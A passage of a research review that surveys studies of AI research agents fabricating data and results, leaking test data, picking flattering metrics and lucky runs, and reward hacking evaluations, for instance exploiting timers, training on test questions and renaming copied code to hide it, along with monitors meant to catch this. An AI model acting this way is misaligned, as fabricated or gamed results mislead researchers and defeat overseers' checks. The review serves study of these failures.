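One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5%, which it defined as the share of trials in which the program reached its goal. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of measuring the rate. FabScore classed this as experiment fabrication.

Of the 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, couldn't check 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. It used "fabricated" broadly, to cover incorrectly coded formulas, steps run in a different order from the one in the paper and ordinary bugs, as well as made-up results. It also applied the label to numbers that disagreed with the logs, and those numbers could be invented, misattributed or miscopied.

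Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,479 fabricated claims by cause, which allows a rough estimate of the size of the narrower category. Simulated or hardcoded values replaced part of the experiment in 44.6% of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, and mock data replaced real data in 64.6% of the 99 data fabrications. Together these are about 590 claims, or 8% of all claims checked. Some of the numbers that contradict the logs may also belong in this category.

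Six people with AI research experience checked the 144 suspected fabrications that the agent had flagged in 30 papers. Two of them assessed each one independently and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%, though they could see the agent's explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They agreed with the agent's category for 119 of the 142.

Precision doesn't measure how many fabrications the agent missed, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure that separately, but their comparison of two coding agents gives some indication. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used for the full audit, had the 98.6% precision. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, flagged 337 fabrications in the same 30 papers, and the experts confirmed 270 of them. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in a similar way, Claude Code found at most 53%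 of the real fabrications (142 of 270). In that case, the 21.2% is probably an underestimate by FabScore's own definition.

The first AI Scientist wrote 30 of the papers, using four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLR-Agent wrote 30 using models from 2025, and FARS, an automated system from 2026, wrote 30 using models that Chen and colleagues couldn't identify. The other 54 were submissions to the Agents4Science conference, where people could help the AI authors. The table's fifth column leaves out claims that the agent couldn't check.

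| Source | Verified | Could not check | Fabricated | Fabricated, among checkable claims | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (first version) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 14% | 13 of 30 |
| MLR-Agent | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 55% | 15 of 30 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 37% | 16 of 27 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 64% | 22 of 27 |
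| FARS | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3 of 30 |

The agent could check less than a third of the claims in the accepted Agents4Science papers, and it found 37% of those to be fabricated. As a share of all claims, the rate was 11.7%, compared with 13.9% for the AI Scientist's papers, but the lower rate doesn't show that the Agents4Science papers were more reliable, because so many of their claims couldn't be checked. Fewer accepted papers than rejected ones contained a fabrication, but with 27 papers in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

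The first AI Scientist fabricated no data, probably because its template supplies the dataset. MLR-Agent has no template and must find or build everything the experiment needs, so it has more opportunities to fail. About half of its claims were fabricated, but all of these were in half of its papers.

FARS did much better than the rest, but a table in one of its papers gave a difference of about 10 percentage points where the saved results file had 2.2. A verified claim can also be unsound. An experiment with overlapping training and test data could pass verification if the paper reported its output correctly.

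Chen and colleagues also compared FabScore's findings with the AI-written reviews for Agents4Science. FabScore found 1,027 fabrications in 38 of the submissions, but the reviews raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8%). Most of the reviews that caught something pointed out a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% pointed out a mismatch between the paper and its code.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

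Both of Chen's studies examined MLR-Agent's approach, in which Claude Code runs the experiments. *MLR-Bench* found invented data in eight of ten tasks. *FabScore* used a broader definition of fabrication but found at least one instance in only 15 of 30 papers. The studies differed in their judges, their samples and what they counted. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and because of them an average of the two rates would not be meaningful.

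The other audits are even less alike. Beel and colleagues counted papers with wrong numbers, Gaddipati and colleagues counted reviews in which a person suspected a problem, and the Tokyo team looked for faults in papers it had selected for quality. A count of papers with errors also depends on their length, because a paper with more numbers has more chances to contain a wrong one. The accepted Agents4Science papers average roughly 90 numbers each, and MLR-Agent's papers average roughly 18.

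FabScore's overall rate of 21.2% depends on how many papers the team took from each source. The rate would be about 26% without the papers from FARS, and adding more of them would lower it even though no system had become more reliable.

Most of these results also come from superseded models. Beel and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and *MLReplicate*, though published in 2026, tested systems running mainly on models of a similar age. The experiments in *MLR-Bench* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Tokyo system used Claude Sonnet 4, which came out later in 2025. These studies are still useful because they show how failures happen, such as when a system invents data after a crash.

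Only the FARS figures describe a fully automated system from 2026. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS's low rate may come from more advanced models and from dividing the work among several agents. They couldn't test this because they didn't know which models FARS used and because it also differed from the older systems in other ways.

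## Faults of method that a finished paper hides

A number can match the logs and still mislead, because the agent chose an easy test or reported the luckiest of many runs. The finished paper often doesn't show either. Luo and colleagues used controlled experiments to look for four faults of this kind in two AI scientist systems from 2025. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, picking flattering metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. The systems were the second AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, which carries out a research idea with as much or as little human involvement as the user wants.

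### An invented task

Existing datasets would have made the results hard to interpret, because a language model may have seen a well-known dataset in training, or may choose a dataset because it is popular rather than because it is easy. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule accepts a row if it meets all of several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "an even number of squares", and rejects it otherwise. The AI scientist system has to develop a model that predicts whether the rule accepts a row. Because the team wrote the rules, it knew how hard each dataset was and what score a model could legitimately reach.

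### Choosing benchmarks

In the first experiment, the system had to pick four of 20 datasets for testing its method. The datasets were ranked by difficulty, each harder than the one before in one respect (a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows) and no easier in any other. The team hid this ranking from the system by showing the datasets in random order under five-letter code names. Each came with a supposed best score to date, which the team had set lower for harder datasets.

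Agent Laboratory chose datasets from the list in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four. Random selection would produce that choice about once in 4,845 tries. Removing the best scores from the instructions only lowered the figure to 79.6%.

The AI Scientist did respond to the scores. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 research ideas with the scores and 1,000 without, and about a third of the ideas named their datasets. Without the scores, its choices were spread fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest level. That share rose to 47.1% when it had the scores.

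Choosing easy datasets is probably the mildest of the four faults. The AI Scientist chose its datasets before running any experiments, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which its own method did best. High existing scores also leave less room for improvement, so an easy dataset doesn't help a new method look better than the old ones. But it does raise the paper's reported accuracy, and it leaves open whether the method works on hard cases.

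### Leaking test data

In the second experiment, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test data only or in the training data as well. This limited legitimate test scores to about 80% or 70%. The team ran each system 20 times.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated their own. Luo and colleagues found that the AI Scientist had done this in the five runs where it exceeded the 70% ceiling, scoring 80.3% in one and between 97% and 100% in the other four. Agent Laboratory did it in two runs. It scored 71% on a subset in one, and 66% in the other on data it had generated, according to its logs, to make training or prototyping faster. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers on these runs mentioned the change, and some of the AI Scientist's didn't either.

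This is more serious than choosing an easy benchmark, because a reader would think the system had scored 100% on a dataset it hadn't properly used. *FabScore* would class this as data fabrication. Nothing in the experiment encouraged the systems to swap the data, so the rate of seven in 40 runs is closer to a natural one than most results from controlled experiments, although it comes from one artificial task.

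The absence of leakage is only limited evidence that a system does not leak test data. A system that leaked in 14% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs with no leakage. The team also supplied data already split into training, validation and test sets, so the experiment was unlikely to reproduce the overlap that Yamada and colleagues found in the AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper.

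### Picking flattering metrics

To test whether a system reports only the metric that makes it look good, the investigator needs two metrics that are equally reasonable but give different scores. Luo and colleagues invented a pair. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

SWA = Σ *cᵢaᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the number of different shapes in row *i*, and *aᵢ* is 1 if the model classifies the row correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A row with all four shapes therefore counts four times as much as a row with one. Color-weighted accuracy weights each row by its number of different colors instead.

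The team then made the two metrics disagree by flipping labels in the test data. In one version, it flipped the labels of 30% of the rows with all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more. A simple baseline model scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the color-weighted one. In the other version, the team flipped the labels of 30% of the rows with all four colors, and the baseline scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted metric and 61.6% on the color-weighted one. A system that chose metrics to make its results look better would report the higher score in each version.

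Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less flattering. It settled on that metric while planning, before it had any results. When the instructions listed the color-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape-weighted metric, which was more flattering in those runs.

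The AI Scientist usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and instead used another measure, such as the training loss. The systems chose metrics arbitrarily, but there was little sign in this experiment that they chose them to inflate results. A reviewer who knows the assignment could notice a missing metric from the paper, which is true of few other faults here.

### Selecting after seeing the test scores

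In both systems, a language model with access to the test scores selects which trials to develop and report, although test data should be used only to measure the final version. The reported score therefore partly reflects how well the system searched for a high score.

Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Each set of five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times from each version. A system that relied on validation scores would make the same choices from both versions.

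| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results about half the time when that candidate had the best test score, and never otherwise. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. This may be because Agent Laboratory scores candidates one at a time, while the AI Scientist compares them side by side.

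This is the most serious of the four faults because it comes from the way both systems are built and readers can't detect it from the paper. But the experiment doesn't show how much it has inflated real results. Validation and test scores normally agree far better than in the reversed sets, and in the original sets both systems usually picked the right candidate. Developers could fix the fault fairly easily by hiding the test scores from the program that chooses.

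### Finding the faults with and without run records

Luo and colleagues next tested how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults as an auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked the model whether it was present. They gave the model only the paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
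|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall figures as 53.7% and 81.5%, citing a 2026 version of the study. The figures shown here, 51.4% and 74.0%, come from the 2025 version. In both versions, an auditor with only the paper did little better than chance.

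Part of this gap comes from how the team built the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own output, so the team added them by hand. For data leakage, it changed the code to put test data into the training set and edited the logs to match. If it left the paper unchanged, nothing in the text could have revealed the fault, and an accuracy near 50% was inevitable. But real leakage can be just as hard to see in a paper. The team found the overlap in the AI Scientist's workshop paper when it examined the code.

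An accuracy of 74% is also less useful than it sounds, because half of the test projects had the fault. If only one project in ten had it, then out of 1,000 projects the auditor would correctly flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. An auditor this unreliable could help people decide which projects to check first, but it couldn't replace human reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

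### Tasks with no honest way to finish

More recent models show similar strengths and weaknesses. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Each model ran as a simple agent that could execute code, read and write files, and produce a report. It could finish the task or quit with an explanation, and quitting was the correct response.

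One task asked for a maintenance schedule based on sensor data from industrial machines, but the data file contained only column headings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average temperatures and vibration levels, and wrote a schedule for machines that did not appear in the file. In another task, a retailer set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so high sales led to high advertising spending as well as the reverse. Gemini noted this problem in a code comment but did not correct for it, and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%.

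Human graders found misconduct in 15.6% of the 231 runs and flawed work without misconduct in another 18.6%, for a total of 34.2% with problems. Misconduct ranged from one of 33 tasks for Claude to 12 of 33 for Kimi 2.5 Pro.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary research, because Yang and colleagues designed every task to elicit problems. The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. The benchmark has 11 categories with three tasks each. Four categories together produced only two problems in 84 runs, and excluding them would raise the overall rate to 52%.

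None of the models peeked at test data or reported only favorable metrics, two faults that machine learning textbooks warn against. This broadly agrees with what Luo and colleagues found in older systems. The models did much worse when they lacked something the task required. In tasks that required a particular tool or procedure, such as calling an online service without the necessary access key, 20 of 21 runs had problems. When the data were missing, all seven models made up data, and only some of them said so.

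Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of the instructions, which Chen's team had not done in *MLR-Bench*. When they removed the wording that pressed the agent to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents still generated synthetic data just as often, but they were more open about having done so.

Run records may not settle such cases either, because an agent can write false statements in them. When asked to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a full procedure, Kimi filled the gaps with specific values, including a centrifuge speed, and attributed them to a comparison with the literature. An auditor would have had to check the notebook to find that the values weren't in it.

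### The luckiest of several runs

Reporting only the best of ten runs can create a false improvement. Suppose an agent trains the same model ten times, changing only the random seed, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score would be about 0.77 points too high on average. The mean of all ten runs doesn't have this bias, and its standard error is about 0.16 points.

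Keeping the best of several attempts is reasonable when the goal is a single good program. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Across repeated runs with the same agent and model, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.011. Choosing whichever of three programs scored best on one set of flights raised the score on a separate set by 0.008, close to the 0.009 expected if the differences between programs were entirely real. But a researcher who wants to know whether a method works needs the average score, because the next person to use the method will get an ordinary run.

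Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for cases between these two extremes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, *h*² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. If the test questions are fresh, the winner's measured gain is too high on average by

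(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

κ is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. In the example with ten seeds, the runs have no real differences, so *h*² is 0 and the formula gives the full 0.77. If half the variance were real, the overstatement would be half as large.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions. A small Qwen model received a short instruction for a task, such as classifying questions or solving arithmetic problems, and wrote four new versions. If the best one beat the current version on a set of selection questions, it became the new instruction. The loop ran for 20 rounds with the same selection questions each time. The team scored the results on 600 held-out questions as well.

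The final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than on the held-out questions when the loop used 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. In one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the loop's score on its 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse, so there were few real improvements to select and many scores that were higher by chance.

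Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the final instructions overall, but a simple correction made the reported gain more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations on top of the loop's 1,280. The remaining error is still about as large as many of the gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred fresh questions.

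The study didn't test research agents, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have, so the gaps may be a different size in agents that use those models. But AIDE, autoresearch and the second AI Scientist also keep the versions that score best, so they are exposed to the same bias whenever differences between versions are small compared with the noise.

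### Selection in ordinary runs

Tests with reversed scores or empty data files show what a system can do under conditions an investigator has arranged, but measuring how often it does the same thing otherwise requires records of runs that nobody manipulated.

One such case is InnovationEval, a test from the research organization Epoch AI in which agents try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they haven't seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique in the first round teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

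The improvements that agents claimed were partly due to selecting the best results. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who summarize Owen's full report, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

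Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes the bias worse. Suppose ten identical runs vary independently on four datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on each. The run with the best average across the datasets will be about 0.38 points too high, because some of the luck cancels out. If the agent instead takes the best run for each dataset, it combines real results from different runs, and each figure will be about 0.77 points too high, as will their average.

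InnovationEval shows that recent agents select results in this way even when the task isn't designed to induce it. It covers only one research problem, so it doesn't establish how often agents do this in general.

*Open-Endedness Bench* comes closer to measuring how often agents mistake luck for progress. Its developers used a language model to identify what agents concluded from each experiment in the logs of 119 existing runs, then compared those conclusions with the real results where the logs contained them. They could do this for 310 experiments in the speedrun logs, where only 16% of the supposed improvements were real. Agents were much better at recognizing failure, since only 1% of the results they read as no improvement were improvements.

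Noise was the main cause of the false improvements. Running the same configuration twice changed the result more than most of the agents' modifications did. Because agents built on nearly all of their supposed improvements, 60% of follow-up experiments (194 of 324) started from one that wasn't real. An agent writing a paper about such a run could present each false improvement as a tested part of the method. These figures come from at most eight runs of one task, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere.

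On a second task, improving the design of computer chips, 29% of the claimed improvements were real. The agents' judgments were no better than chance, since 31% of the experiments they drew no conclusion from also beat the run's best result. They built on supposed improvements less often, 52% of the time, and on supposed failures 60% of the time.

The agents made these mistakes while working, and the mistakes don't necessarily end up in the final result. A speedrun agent can still submit a program that is truly faster. In the logs, agents also deliberately picked lucky seeds, but rarely. In 91 runs in which agents trained small language models, the judge found four cases of improper conduct by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In three of these, the agent repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and kept the best score.

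Selection can also favor runs with other faults. In the main set of 312 flight-delay runs, ten broke the rules on data. Some trained on the labeled evaluation data, and others calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict, much like the mistake the Tokyo team saw during development. These ten were only 3% of the runs, but they produced the seven highest scores, and excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. At that rate, any ten runs have about a 28% chance of including at least one that broke the rules, and someone who keeps the highest score will often keep that one.

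## Reward hacking on metric-scored research tasks

The flight-delay agents that trained on the evaluation data raised their scores without getting better at predicting delays. Metric-scored tasks are especially prone to this reward hacking because an agent can spend hours trying anything that might raise its score.

Making a program run faster is a simple example. The agent receives a slow program and a scoring script, which runs the old and new versions on test inputs, checks that the outputs match and divides the old time by the new one. A better algorithm raises this score, but so does a program that stores the answers to the test inputs, skips work that the script doesn't check or interferes with the clock. Real speed-ups are usually limited, perhaps to a factor of two or three, while false ones can be far larger.

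An agent can find such a flaw without looking for it. If one of its many attempts happens to exploit the flaw, that attempt will probably score highest, so the agent will keep it and build on it.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the problem as a gap between an output's true value *r\** and its score *r̃*:

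Δ = *r\** − *r̃*

At first, better scores usually go with better work. Strong optimization moves the search toward unusual outputs that the designers of the score didn't anticipate, and these can score well even when they have little real value.

### False speed-ups

Sakana AI encountered reward hacking with its AI CUDA Engineer, which it announced in February 2025. The system rewrites operations from PyTorch, a machine learning library, as kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. It then tries many variants to find faster ones. The company claimed that the kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch.

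Outsiders who tested the kernels couldn't confirm the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster, Sakana AI then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In some cases, this let a kernel avoid the check for correct output. The company apologized and revised the work.

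Its later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduces a stricter benchmark. The paper describes kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, an existing public benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The team still reports kernels that beat PyTorch in practical applications under the stricter scoring, so the original claim was greatly exaggerated but had some basis.

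KernelBench's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab also tightened their scoring. *KernelBench v0.1* supports a wider range of random test inputs and sets problem sizes so that the fixed time needed to launch a kernel doesn't dominate the measured time.

The problem has also appeared in live programming competitions open to people and coding agents. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report entries that manipulated the timer and others with physically impossible scores. The impossible scores are the easiest to catch. A processor that can read at most 3 terabytes a second needs at least a millisecond to read 3 gigabytes. A kernel that seems to do it in a tenth of that time can't have read all the data, but this test would miss a false speed-up of 20%.

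### METR's observations and PostTrainBench

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported similar behavior in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks. On one task, which asked for a faster version of a program that fine-tunes a language model, o3 hacked in all 21 runs, for instance by copying a model that had already been fine-tuned. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR suggested that the rate might be higher on RE-Bench because agents there can see the whole scoring function.

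PostTrainBench, in which agents try to raise a small model's test score, shows the same unevenness. The agents are not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or substitute another model. An LLM judge reads each run's code and data, and a run that breaks the rules receives the untrained model's score.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents could train four small models, using seven tests. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the models before this training and 51.1% for versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions. The ICML 2026 paper gives a newer best score of 27.9%.

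When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the judge flagged five of them for contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. It raised 23 flags in total. Opus 4.6 had the most, with 12 in 84 runs, and eight of these were on HumanEval, a programming test. It had 12 runs on each test, so if each flag refers to a separate run, it was flagged in two thirds of its HumanEval runs and in 4 of the other 72.

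Some agents loaded the test and trained on it. Others copied test questions into training examples that they labeled synthetic, or studied which questions the model got wrong and generated training data to match those questions. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a working model and then submitted one that its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

The results don't show that reward hacking rises with capability. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, an average of 21.6%, and no flags.

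### Rates in newer studies

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ordinary instructions that neither requested nor forbade hacking. They found hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrower programming tasks.

The rate can be much higher when the data contains a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three prediction tasks. In one, each row of data came from a source, such as a user or a device. The value to predict had two parts: one that the agent could learn from the row's features, and a fixed amount for each source that was unrelated to those features. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test data, so the agent could get a good public score by averaging a source's past values. This didn't work on the hidden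 data, which contained only new sources.

Seven agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were each run 180 times across three tasks. LLM judges classed 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources and 72.5% on the task whose public test contained near-copies of training rows. It was only 16.3% on the third task, where the labels were coin flips and no honest method could beat 50% accuracy.

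Some of these solutions might be reasonable in other settings, such as a company using each customer's history to forecast sales to its existing customers. The judges also counted ordinary optimization as reward hacking if it failed on the hidden data. Half of the runs are more informative because their instructions warned against exploiting repeated sources and duplicates, while the rest had no such warning. The warning lowered the average rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. It helped most with GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the agents showed no significant change.

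*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on 13 long machine learning tasks and found hacks such as inventing result files, altering the evaluation code, training on test data and leaving out unfavorable results. The paper doesn't give an overall rate of hacking, but it reports that in preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

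The two studies' results differ partly because Li and colleagues looked for agents that subverted the measurement, while Prasad and colleagues also counted models that learned a pattern absent from the hidden data. An agent could avoid everything it regards as cheating and still be counted by Prasad and colleagues.

How often agents hack also depends on the task. In a pilot, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents on Karpathy's autoresearch and saw no clear cheating, even after the researchers set unattainable targets and told the agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration. They attribute this to detailed instructions and a fixed procedure for recording every experiment. Rates of hacking range from zero to more than 80%, so no single figure describes how often research agents do it.

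### Large gains from one instruction

An automated search can exploit a flaw in the scoring even if the agent doesn't intend it to. Several methods improve an agent without retraining its model, by rewriting its instructions, stored skills or notes and keeping the versions that score highest. Small gains from these methods are often noise, but some papers report improvements of 10 to 40 percentage points.

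In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks, using three models. From the instructions each method had produced, they picked the one that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that instruction to the original agent. Across 27 model-benchmark combinations with a reported gain above 3 points, this single instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

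The instruction usually exploited a quirk of the scoring. For example, some graders accepted only one answer format. If a grader accepts "1/2" but not "0.5", an agent can gain many points by learning to write fractions, without getting better at mathematics. Other instructions suited a version of a benchmark that differed from the official one.

Zeng and colleagues then repaired the scoring, either by restoring the official evaluation or by grading answers on their meaning, and rescored the same agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. They also reran several of the methods on four benchmarks with repaired scoring, and the gains did not reappear.

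This is strong evidence that the largest gains came mostly from the scoring, though it doesn't show that the methods can never help. On several benchmarks, the original agent did so well under the repaired scoring that it had little room to improve. Learning the required format isn't cheating, but a developer could just tell the agent the format, and the higher score shouldn't be treated as evidence of greater ability.

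Held-out questions might not reveal this mistake, because a preference for fractions raises the score on any question that the same grader marks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, therefore recommend a separate grader as well as separate tasks. They examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements are meant to help it improve further. Only 60% tested the system on tasks that were not used to select changes, and 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process.

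### Why agents take shortcuts

Some violations look unintentional. One of the tests in PostTrainBench has a section labeled "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. In another run, the same agent noted after about two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it used them to generate data without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context window.

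Explicit rules seem to prevent some hacking. When Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from PostTrainBench's instructions in their pilot, agents cheated in four of five runs and scored between 70% and 99% on HumanEval. The researchers saw no cheating in four runs with the rules in place. The samples are very small, and their main experiment showed that a warning often makes little difference.

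Another explanation is that training rewards models for high scores. Developers often train models on tasks with automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, and reward a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues argue that this can teach a model to satisfy the check without doing the work. It fits this explanation that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through this kind of training, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek's V3 on identical tasks. But V3 received different training of its own after the two models' shared starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding scores.

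In other cases, the agent's own words show that it knew what it was doing. MiniMax M2.5 wrote in a code comment that it was repeating the data to overfit to a science test. Kimi K2.5 explained in its script that it was submitting the ready-made model because its own training had failed. Opus 4.6 renamed functions it had copied from HumanEval but kept their logic and test cases, which looks like an attempt to hide the copying. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its hacked solution matched what the user wanted, o3 said no every time.

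Agents can be aware that they are using a shortcut without questioning whether it is valid. For six of the seven agents in *BAITBENCH*, an LLM judge found signs of this awareness in at least 88% of hacked runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacked runs and explicitly questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its hacked runs but submitted the solution anyway.

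Misunderstanding the rules can explain the mislabeled training data, but not the renamed functions. Training that rewards scores could contribute to both problems by making an agent less careful about rules and more willing to break rules it understands. Clearer instructions can help with misunderstandings, but an agent that knowingly breaks a rule needs an outside check.

### What stricter scoring and monitoring catch

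Removing the opportunity to hack can be very effective. On the tasks from the DeepSeek comparison, limiting agents' access and tightening the evaluation lowered the hacking rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing the share of correct solutions. Asking agents to monitor their own work has a weaker record. In a pilot by Prasad and colleagues with three runs per condition, telling agents to log their experiments eliminated cheating. When a larger test asked agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it, the hacking rate was 56.3%, compared with 55.6% without this request.

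*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an LLM judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks in programming tasks, and that adding held-out tests brought little improvement.

Long research runs are harder to monitor. Li and colleagues built a test from 169 runs with a median of 264 commands and more than a million characters each. At least half of the runs contained only one hacking command. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands in an average run, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 69% and 55%.

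Every run in this test contained a hack, so the results don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag a run without one. A language model inserted the hacks in 128 of the runs. The other 41 contained natural hacks that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged and people had confirmed, so the test may lack the kinds of natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol tends to miss.

A low detected rate has the same limitation. *RSI-Master* (2026) defines its hacking rate as the share of an agent's submissions affected by a violation. GPT-6 examines the logs, data and scores, and human experts recheck every violation it finds. The recheck removes false alarms but can't find violations that GPT-6 missed, so the confirmed rate is a lower bound. If a judge catches 73% of hacked runs and correctly flags 12 runs out of 84, it has missed about four more. For the same reason, Gemini 3.1 Pro's clean record on PostTrainBench doesn't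 prove it never broke the rules.

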